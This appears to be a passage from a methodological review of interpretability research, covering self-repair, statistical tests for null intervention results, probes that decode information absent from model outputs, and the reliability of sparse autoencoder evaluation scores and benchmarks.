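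Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of existing opposition. On their task, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of self-repair. However, they tested one kind of judgement and chose units whose weights favour or oppose words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Seven of the ten heads they tested on the Mary-and-John task fitted the same pattern. Gong and colleagues call the backups in that task dormant, but their own figure of 0.57 before any removal shows that the backups were already contributing.

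Compensation can also weaken steering. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled the previous layer's contribution, the opposition grew. In some directions, the next layer almost exactly cancelled a small change, so a push along one of these directions could disappear one layer later. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be why steering often takes very strong pushes, but they did not test it.

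### Edits that are incomplete or in the wrong place

An incomplete edit can make a property the network uses look unused. Suppose the property raises a unit from 0 to 10, and a later layer's output depends only on whether the unit exceeds 0.5. An edit that removes 90% of the signal leaves the unit at 1, so the output stays the same. Researchers can test for this by training new probes on the edited activations to see whether the property is still decodable, and by checking that the edit works on information the network is known to need. The edit in the bracket study failed the second test. Removing the decoded identity of the next closing bracket did little damage, although the model needed that identity to answer correctly.

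The layer and token of an edit matter because attention moves information between tokens. Suppose a model works out the tense of a sentence at the verb and copies it to the last token at layer 10. Erasing tense from the verb at layer 12 is too late, and erasing it from the last token at layer 8 is too early. Tucker and colleagues found that edits to earlier layers typically had larger effects. A null result at one layer and token is therefore weak evidence about the others. Even an edit to the right activation can be in the wrong direction. In the two-number network, for example, a change along (1, −1) cancels in the output.

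Erasing a property from every token at one layer removes all the copies available to later layers, since they receive only what that layer passes on. But later layers may recompute the property from the remaining information. A null result would then show that the network can do without the erased state, but the network might still use the property.

### Measures that cannot show the effect

Tucker and colleagues also tested two versions of BERT trained on natural language inference and found no evidence that either used grammatical structure. One model was already right on 99% of the test sentences, so giving it the correct structure could hardly raise its accuracy. On another set of sentences, both models always answered that the second sentence followed from the first, and no edit moved the predicted probabilities by more than 1 percentage point. If those probabilities were close to 1,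 the underlying scores could still have changed substantially. With two possible answers, reducing the gap between their scores from 10 to 6 lowers the probability of the favoured answer by only about 0.24 percentage points. The score gap would have been a more sensitive measure.

Averages can also hide an effect, because gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others. Swapping Coconut's latent vectors changed far more answers than the shift in accuracy suggested.

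Researchers may also miss an effect by measuring only the final output. Mueller re-examined how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list. An earlier analysis, which kept only features that affected the predicted number, had found a feature for "the next item" with no apparent inputs. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead and found a chain of earlier features, from individual numbers to sequences of numbers to increasing sequences. These earlier features matter to how the model processes a list, even if removing one doesn't measurably change the answer.

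### Interventions that were never delivered

A programming mistake can attach an edit to the wrong part of a network or let the original value overwrite it. Recording the activation after the edit will catch this. An edit can also run correctly but not change the information as intended, which is harder to notice.

Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a problem of dose. On their scale, a dose of +1 leaves a unit at its ordinary value, 0 moves it midway between its values for the two classes, and −1 gives it the other class's value. Suppose a unit is 3 when a property is present and 1 when it is absent. Setting the unit to zero on an input with the property gives a dose of −2, which overshoots the other class's value of 1. On an input without the property, the same edit gives a dose of +2. It moves the unit further from 3 and so strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. Replacing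 the value with one from another input of the same class may change nothing. Setting the unit to the midpoint, 2, removes the distinction for both kinds of input.

### What a null result needs to show statistically

Suppose an experimenter removes a property and records how much the score gap between the right and wrong answers falls on each prompt. The average fall is the effect size. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true average, calculated by a method whose intervals contain that average in 95% of repeated experiments. A result is "not significant" at the usual 5% level when this interval includes zero, but the interval may also include large effects.

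Equivalence testing checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. Before seeing the results, the experimenter chooses a bound δ, the smallest effect that would count against the claim. Two one-sided tests then check whether the effect is above −δ and whether it is below δ. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ.

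In the following example, δ is 0.10 and the changes on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 1, so the average change over n prompts has a standard error of 1/√n. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, and the 90% interval extends 1.645.

| Experiment | Prompts | Average fall | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant? | Equivalent to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
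| A | 100 | 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.32 | −0.04 to 0.28 | No | No |
| B | 2,500 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.04 | No | Yes |
| C | 2,500 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Yes | Yes |

Experiments A and B both found no significant effect, but only B supports the claim that the effect is negligible. A could not have supported that claim whatever average effect it measured, because its 90% interval is 0.33 wide and the bounds are only 0.20 apart. If the true effect were zero, an experimenter would need about 860 prompts for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. Experiment C found an effect that is probably real but smaller than the chosen bound.

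The freezing experiment by Gong and colleagues shows the same difference. After removing the three main heads, they also froze two other groups of eight heads. Freezing a group chosen by a simpler score lowered the gap by 0.03 ± 0.08, and freezing a random group lowered it by 0.27 ± 0.37. If these are averages and standard deviations over the four sets of prompts, neither drop is significantly different from zero, but the 90% intervals are −0.06 to 0.12 and −0.17 to 0.71, respectively. The second interval includes 0.57, the loss from freezing the known backups, so the experiment doesn't show that the random heads were irrelevant.

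Researchers also need to know the noise floor, which is how much the measure changes when an edit has no relevant content. Replacing an activation with its own value should change nothing beyond rounding error, while random edits of the same size show how much general disturbance moves the measure. An effect below the floor may still exist. In the larger Pythia models, for example, the steering effects were smaller than those of typical random edits.

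A positive control tests whether the experiment could have found an effect. It applies the same kind of edit, at the same layer and tokens, to information that the network is known to use. Replacing the whole activation is a weaker control. It shows that the site matters, but such a large edit may change behaviour even when a subtle one would not. Tucker and colleagues showed that their method worked in two other versions of BERT, which makes their null results for the inference models more credible. A successful edit in the inference models themselves would have been better evidence.

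### When the label is justified

To call a state epiphenomenal, researchers should specify the property, the layer and tokens, the behaviour and its measure, the range of inputs, and the largest effect they would treat as negligible. They then need at least these results:

1. A probe decodes the property from the state on held-out inputs, and controls make it unlikely that the probe is reading something else.
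2. New probes confirm that the edit removed the property or replaced its value, and that other information survived.
3. A positive control at the same site changes the behaviour by more than the bound.
4. Removing the property and replacing its value both have effects equivalent to zero, on inputs where the property should affect the behaviour if the network uses it. Changes on individual prompts do not merely cancel in the average.
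5. The effects remain equivalent to zero when the experimenter removes other known copies and prevents suspected backups from responding, and the behaviour can still change under these conditions.

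## Models whose internal state holds an answer that their output lacks

Sometimes a probe recovers the right answer from a model's activations while the model's output is wrong. The probe and the model are seldom tested in the same way, however. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples that show what counts as a right answer, but they give the model only a prompt and score its written reply by a rule they choose. The mismatch therefore does not by itself show that the model has the answer and fails to use it.

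### Missed hazards in patient messages

In a March 2026 preprint, *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether language models notice dangers in messages about patients. They used 400 short cases, which physicians labelled as hazardous or benign. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. A reply counted as a detection if it included a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

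Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and raised no alarm on 216 of the 256 benign cases. A linear probe at layer 23 separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its behaviour.

The subtraction mixes two measures, sensitivity and AUROC. A system that flagged every message as hazardous would have a sensitivity of 100% but an AUROC of only 50%. The preprint's other figures allow fairer comparisons. The AUROC of a system that only answers yes or no is the average of its accuracy on hazardous cases and its accuracy on benign ones. The probe made 15 errors in 400 cases, so it found at least 129 of the 144 hazards.

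| Measure | Probe at layer 23 | Qwen's replies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 98.2% | 64.8% | 33 |
| Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.3% | 26 |
| Sensitivity | At least 89.6% | 45.1% | At least 44 |

The gap is large on every measure, but much of it comes from the list of phrases. The prompt presented each message as coming from a care coordinator, so Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the list. With a better list, Qwen's measured sensitivity rose to 72.9%, and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39.

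### Four attempts to correct the misses

Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of turning missed hazards into detections, using the original list of phrases. They tested one on Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of 33,732 medical concepts, and the others on Qwen. The table also shows how many correct detections each edit eliminated. The figures for Steerling cover only the cases the physician wrote.

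| Edit | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: 20 hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: 20 random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 SAE features set to new values, hazard or random | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
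| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random push, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random push, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling results look like noise. Setting 20 random concepts to zero changed 55 of 132 verdicts, though it should have changed almost none, because more than 99.9% of the concept values were below 0.01 and the median was about 0.00001. This may be because the baseline replies were drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities. If every reply were a fresh draw with the baseline's 36% chance of an alarm, running the model again without any edit would correct 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the detections. The random edit corrected 31% and lost 62%. Basu and colleagues suggest that information bypasses the concept layer, as it can in the concept models described earlier, but the noise would have hidden most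 effects whether or not it does.

In the SAE experiment, no verdict changed. Basu and colleagues infer that later layers compensated for the edit. That would require perfect compensation for all 144 hazards under three different edits, including a random one, although a random push at layer 23 changed 14 verdicts. An edit that never reached the model, or was too weak to change its verdicts, would explain the result at least as well. Basu and colleagues set each hazard feature to its average value in detected cases, or to twice that value in one condition, and the average may be close to the value the feature already had in missed cases.

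The SAE was also poor. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. It was hardly sparse, with about 1,455 features active at a time. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and changed 20 of them. If hundreds of features carry overlapping information about the same property, changing 20 may leave most of that information in place. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether Qwen uses the information, or about what a better SAE could do.

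The last two methods both pushed the activation along the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards. Both are steering, although Basu and colleagues call the version at layer 22 activation patching. Weak pushes did no better than random ones. Strong pushes corrected about four times as many verdicts as they made wrong, but Basu and colleagues ran no random push at strength 10. They also tested the directions on the same cases they had used to compute them. The counts leave out benign messages, so the pushes may also have caused many false alarms. Some corrections may be changes of wording, since about half of the 79 misses came from the list of phrases.

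Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods correct a minority of errors at best, and their experiments support this for the two models tested. But failing to correct an answer with an internal state does not show that the state is unused, and none of the four methods removed the information that the probe decodes.

### Rival explanations and the controls that separate them

At least three different situations produce a good probe and a bad output:

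- **Unused answer.** The network works out the answer, but its output doesn't depend on the result.
- **The probe's own work.** The activations preserve the input, and the probe learns from its labels how to get the answer from it.
- **Hidden by the format.** The model would give the right answer to a differently worded prompt, or has already given it in words that the scoring rule misses.

| Explanations to separate | Control | How to read it |
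|---|---|---|
| Unused answer, or the probe's own work | Train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels and the same held-out cases | If it matches the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model worked anything out |
| Unused answer, or hidden by the format | Reword the question, compare the probabilities of fixed answers, and have people read the replies | If the right answer appears, the model can use the information, and the first prompt or scoring rule concealed this |
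| The probe's own work, or hidden by the format | Use the probe's training labels to choose a prompt or an alarm threshold for the model's own answer | If the model catches up with the probe, the format was to blame. If it stays wrong and the text classifier succeeds, the probe probably did the work |

If a text classifier fails to find the answer in a model's output, the model may still use the answer for some inputs or in some other behaviour. Proving that the answer is unused still requires an intervention. But the controls are easy to run, and without them it is hard to know what to look for when intervening.

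In the hazard study, the text alone contained strong clues. Labelling every physician-written case hazardous and every real message benign would find 91.7% of the hazards, twice as many as Qwen found, with an AUROC of 0.83. The probe must have detected more than the source of each text, because it made 15 errors and this rule would make 80. The extra information may still have been vocabulary. The probe read the average activation over all the tokens in the prompt, and its AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, where the tokens have exchanged little or no information and the average essentially summarizes which words occur. Later layers added less than 0.02. Basu and colleagues did not train a classifier on the text alone, but these figures suggest that it would have done well.

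Besides the missing phrases, the format also contributed to the gap between the probe and Qwen's replies. The physicians' hazards included 37 cases about privacy or about patients not taking their prescriptions. A sensible reply to a breach of privacy doesn't need to tell anyone to call a doctor, so the scoring rule could count it as a miss. The probe was trained on hundreds of labelled examples, so it could learn that such cases counted as hazards. Qwen's internal state may still hold information that its replies don't use about some of the 39 hazards it missed under the better list, but the study doesn't show this.

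### Questions that have no answer

An unreviewed 2026 experiment found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It used 3,369 questions from an existing collection, including 1,031 with no definite answer, for example because they were subjective or about the future. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes). But the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

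It also declined 641 of the answerable questions (27.4%). Its refusals therefore hardly depended on answerability, and it declined answerable questions slightly more often than unanswerable ones. A weak internal signal does not explain why the model answered unanswerable questions. Along the direction between the two class averages, the unanswerable questions that it answered lay slightly further to the unanswerable side (−1.82) than those it declined (−1.47), while answerable questions averaged about +1.5.

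The model seems to ignore this state, but the rival explanations haven't been ruled out here either. The answerable questions came from quiz-style collections, while the compilers of the test gathered the unanswerable ones separately, so a classifier trained on the text might separate them by style. Refusing may also be the wrong measure. Some of the quiz questions are obscure, and a model that doesn't know the answer is right to say so. Conversely, a thoughtful reply to a subjective question may discuss several views without refusing. Another language model with 3 billion parameters judged whether each reply was a refusal, and a person checked only 15 of its decisions. Nobody edited the answerability direction to see whether refusals changed.

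### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoided the mismatch between measures by scoring internal and external knowledge in the same way. For each question, they collected a set of right and wrong answers and counted how often a score put a right answer above a wrong one:

K = pairs in the right order / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

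This measure is close to an AUROC computed within a single question. An external score uses only the probabilities of the model's output tokens. It can be the probability of producing the answer, that probability corrected for length, or the probability of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe trained on other questions and applied to the model's activation after the model has processed the question and a proposed answer.

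One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. When answers were ranked by Gemma 2 9B's probability of producing them, the right answer came first in three pairs, because the model strongly favoured "BMW". Ranking by its probability of saying "True" put the right answer first in five pairs, and ranking by the probe's score did so in all eight.

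Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For every model and type of question, the probe had a higher average K than the best external score. The relative difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

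Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 attempts raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer wherever the attempts lacked it, accuracy rose to 32.0%. According to Gekhman and colleagues, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) had already used a probe to choose among 30 answers.

The probe's training and test questions were different, so it cannot have learned from its labels who wrote a particular book. But it may partly have learned to separate well-formed names of real things from garbled ones. Its right examples were answers the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token, while its wrong examples came from random sampling at a high temperature, which tends to produce odder text. Separating names this way could help an answer taken from a database rank above 1,000 of the model's guesses. To test this, researchers could add a right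 answer from a different question, such as a real record label that is wrong for this artist, and see whether the probe ranks it first too.

Even if the probe does detect correctness, it reads an activation that exists only after someone has supplied the answer, so this isn't quite a case of a model ignoring its own state. While the model is composing its reply, the fact may be stored in the weights without appearing in any activation. People can similarly fail to recall a name that they would recognise at once. The question's format also matters, since asking the model whether an answer was true gave the best external score in every setting and brought out part of what its replies lacked.

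### Visual features that do not reach the answer

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model through a small network called a projector. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of the encoder's features alone with that of the full model. In the matching tasks, one picture had a marked point and a second had four lettered points. To test the encoder alone, the researchers chose the lettered point whose feature vector was most similar to that of the marked point. The full model had to name the letter. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the DINOv2 encoder, and the last column shows the full model's accuracy when it was given a blank image.

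| Task | Encoder features | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two photographs | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match corresponding parts of objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match the style of a painting | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

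For several of these tasks, the model would have done just as well without seeing the picture. Comparing feature vectors requires no labels, so it gives stronger evidence than a trained probe, except in the depth task, for which Fu and colleagues trained an extra network. The encoder's weights were the same in both tests, so the model had not lost the features through further training. In the four tasks that Fu and colleagues followed through the layers, the features generally remained good enough inside the language model, with some sharp drops at its last layer.

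They also tested the prompt by training up to ten extra vectors to put in front of the question, using 1,000 examples of each task. Accuracy improved only slightly. On most tasks, training the language model itself helped more than training the encoder or the projector. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) similarly found no significant benefit from adapting the encoder in addition to the language model. These results make it unlikely that the features or the wording of the prompt cause the problem.

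The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because the researchers gave the similarity calculation the locations of the marked points, while the model had to find the dots, read the letters and understand that it should compare the points. The features contained enough information to work out the answer, but nothing shows that the model ever compared the points and then discarded the result.

Other vision-language models do draw on their visual features. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that models with better visual information in their language layers also did better on tests of perception. It also found that some information had been lost, since on three of six tasks the language model's image features did worse than those of the original encoder before it was trained further with the language model. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can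 Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, restricted how parts of an image could exchange information in three models and found that the language model could largely make up for weaker features. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy in four families of models, without any training, by highlighting the image regions their deeper layers already attended to. These models could evidently use more of the image when it was highlighted, so their use of it may be better described as weak than as absent.

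### Confidence that moves with accuracy

*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a general split between internal states and outputs. The researchers trained probes to predict from a model's last-layer activation how often it would answer a question correctly. They treated this prediction as the model's internal confidence, then tested whether changes inside the model affected this confidence and the model's answers in the same way. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five sets of questions, mostly about facts.

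In one experiment, researchers replaced the input vectors for a question's subject with zeros, then restored the original activation at one location at a time. If the same parts of the network produce both the answer and the confidence, a restoration that brings the probability of the right answer halfway back should also bring the probe's reading halfway back. For most models and questions, this proportional relationship explained more than 60% of the variation in the probability of the right answer.

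In another experiment, Teplica and colleagues deleted one attention layer or MLP at a time. Across 38 combinations of model and question set, changes in the probe's reading explained a median of 33% of the variation in accuracy. The relationship was significant at the 5% level in 36 of them. When they deleted random groups of components instead, it was significant in all but one case. They conclude that the probe's reading and the model's accuracy depend on largely the same parts of the network.

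The confidence that a probe reads is therefore probably connected to the process that produces the answer. But shared components don't show that the model uses this confidence signal when it answers. The probe reads the last layer, so damage almost anywhere earlier can disturb both the probe and the answer, and deleting some layers ruins the model's language altogether. Teplica and colleagues never edited the confidence direction itself. They also point out, citing *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, that such probes do poorly on kinds of data they weren't trained on.

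Their probe also had a different target from those in the hazard and answerability studies. It predicted whether the model would be right, so a low reading before a wrong answer was a correct prediction and didn't conflict with the output. The restoration experiment excluded questions where the model gave the right first token a probability of 5% or less. This removed the cases where the model was confidently wrong, in which a correct answer hidden in its activations would be most surprising.

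## What scores for learned features and representational similarity measure

Researchers train a probe to detect a property they have chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features without labels, and a single SAE can return tens of thousands of them. That is too many to test by hand, so researchers judge them with automatic scores. They use other scores to compare the activations of whole networks. Most of these scores depend only on what the activations contain, so, like a probe's accuracy, they don't show whether that information affects the network's behaviour.

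### What the usual SAE scores compute

An SAE's encoder computes a strength zᵢ for each feature, nearly always zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation h as

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where each dᵢ is a learned direction and b is a constant vector. A common training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most features inactive. Neither depends on the model's output. The table shows which common scores depend on it.

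| Score | What researchers compute | What earns a good score | Role of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations | Copying the parts of the activation that vary most | None |
| Sparsity | Average number of active features per token | Using few features at a time | None |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts, from a description of a feature, which texts activate it | Responding to texts that are easy to describe | None |
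| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a probe that sees only one or a few features | Having a feature that matches a labelled concept | None |
| TPP and SCR | How far deleting features changes the readings of chosen probes | Affecting the intended probe and no other | None |
| Loss score | How much less the model's predictions suffer when ĥ replaces h than when zeros do | Keeping what the model needs to predict text | Tests the whole reconstruction |
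| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one fact about a subject and leaves others alone | Clean edits | Tests the swapped features |
| Steering score | Ratings of text that the model writes while a feature is amplified | On-topic, fluent text that follows the instruction | Tests the amplified feature |

TPP (targeted probe perturbation) and SCR (spurious correlation removal) both delete features, but they measure the result with probes, so they don't test whether the network uses those features.

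An SAE can explain nearly all of an activation's variance and still drop information that the next layer uses. Suppose an activation is (10a, b), where a and b are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The next layer multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 1, then adds them, so the output is a + b. An SAE that copied the first number and dropped the second would explain 100/101 of the activation's variance, or 99%, but the output would lose half its variance.

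The loss score would reveal this error, but it can't show which features matter. SAEs with similar loss scores can also differ on other measures. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that SAEs trained end to end did notably worse than others on RAVEL, TPP and SCR, despite similar loss scores.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In the preprint *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. When every direction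 was equally common, the fourth kind recovered 99.9% of them. Another kind explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

### Interpretable features in an untrained transformer

Probe accuracy and automated interpretability scores can both be high for untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with a copy from before its first training step, and with two copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A further control gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

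For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from the texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest model.

One feature from the middle of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about staff at a tennis club, training simulators or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe because each word still has its own vector, and random layers keep those vectors distinct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, but features in the random models stayed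 tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions.

The experiment shows that an average interpretability score can be high even when the model has learned nothing, so a high score can't be evidence that the features belong to a computation the model has learned. SAEs may still find learned features in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

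### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They report in their abstract that these partly random SAEs "match fully-trained SAEs" on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The evidence is stronger for some of these scores than for others.

The closest matches to fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, interpretability and editing came from a version that was only partly random. Its feature directions started at random and could then move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This restriction is loose, because a direction can meet it and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions are usually almost at right angles, so a feature could move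 a long way towards nearly any useful target. This version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE, and scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90.

When the directions stayed entirely random and only the encoder learned, the SAE explained 58% of the variance. It scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained SAE. A RAVEL score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, or about 0.5 overall. The random directions therefore scored not far above an edit with no effect, and RAVEL did separate them from learned ones.

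In one comparison, sparse probing did not distinguish learned directions from entirely random ones. With a single feature per concept, both reached an accuracy of 0.70. The probe's feature was chosen from the 73,728 in the sparse autoencoder, so some were likely to line up with a concept by chance.

### How well the benchmarks rank SAEs

*SAEBench* (2025) collects most of the scores above into one suite, so that researchers can judge SAEs on more than reconstruction and sparsity. Its main example is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested sets of features. The Matryoshka SAE separated concepts much better than other designs, although its reconstructions were slightly worse.

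Chanin (2026) audited the suite in the preprint *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The last column below shows how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
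| RAVEL, both parts | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, changing the target fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The smallest reliable difference in TPP scores is almost as large as the score itself. When 500 features were deleted, SCR and TPP scores also fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial activations with known features, SCR scores were negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when many features were deleted.

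Even the better scores seldom distinguished similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores differed between variants by more than chance would explain. Four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant ranked first in each of the three training runs.

Sparse probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable of the quality scores. It measures how easily a concept can be read from a few features. The part of RAVEL that measures a change in the model's answer comes closer to testing whether the model uses the features, but it was about nine times as noisy.

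### Features that respond to inputs and features that change outputs

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests detection and steering on the same concepts in Gemma-2 models. The difference between average activations with and without the concept was among the best methods for detection. Writing an instruction in the prompt was the best way to steer, and fine-tuning was second best. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

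Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the SAE results were poor partly because researchers choose features by the texts that activate them. They give each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's direction favours most when passed straight through the output layer. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model processes the prompt "In my experience," and measure the resulting probability of whichever listed token the model ranks highest.

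A feature at layer 8 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. A feature at layer 22 favours "hair" and has an output score of 0.81 but an input score of 0. Amplifying it produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features rarely scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores were high in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both.

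A feature with a low output score is not necessarily epiphenomenal. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature affected the output through later layers that predict what follows the word. The output score did not capture this effect because it covers only the feature's own tokens.

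On AxBench, raters give each text three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The table shows results for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.777 | 0.764 |
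| Difference between averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, all, tested by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but this compares their filtered features with the results in the earlier report. Their unfiltered features already scored higher than those results, and filtering them raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also appear to leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, although the other methods were still tested on those concepts. Whether SAEs can outperform simple baselines is still disputed, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can.

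Interpretability is also only weakly related to steering performance when whole SAEs are compared. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by automated interpretability score and by steering score. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. If there were no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs would steer better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 features active at a time. With about 520 active, it was −0.22, not significantly different from zero.

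Wang and colleagues then selected the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B. Selecting by output score raised it less. They kept whichever subset steered best for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best of several results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it.

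Wang and colleagues add that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the selected features. They support this with a correlation of −0.069 between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so this correlation doesn't show whether interpretable SAEs still steer better after selection.

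### Similarity between networks

Researchers often ask whether two networks, or two layers, represent their inputs in the same way. A common answer is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is high if inputs that are close together in one network's activations are also close together in the other's. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖Σ_XY‖² / (‖Σ_XX‖ ‖Σ_YY‖),

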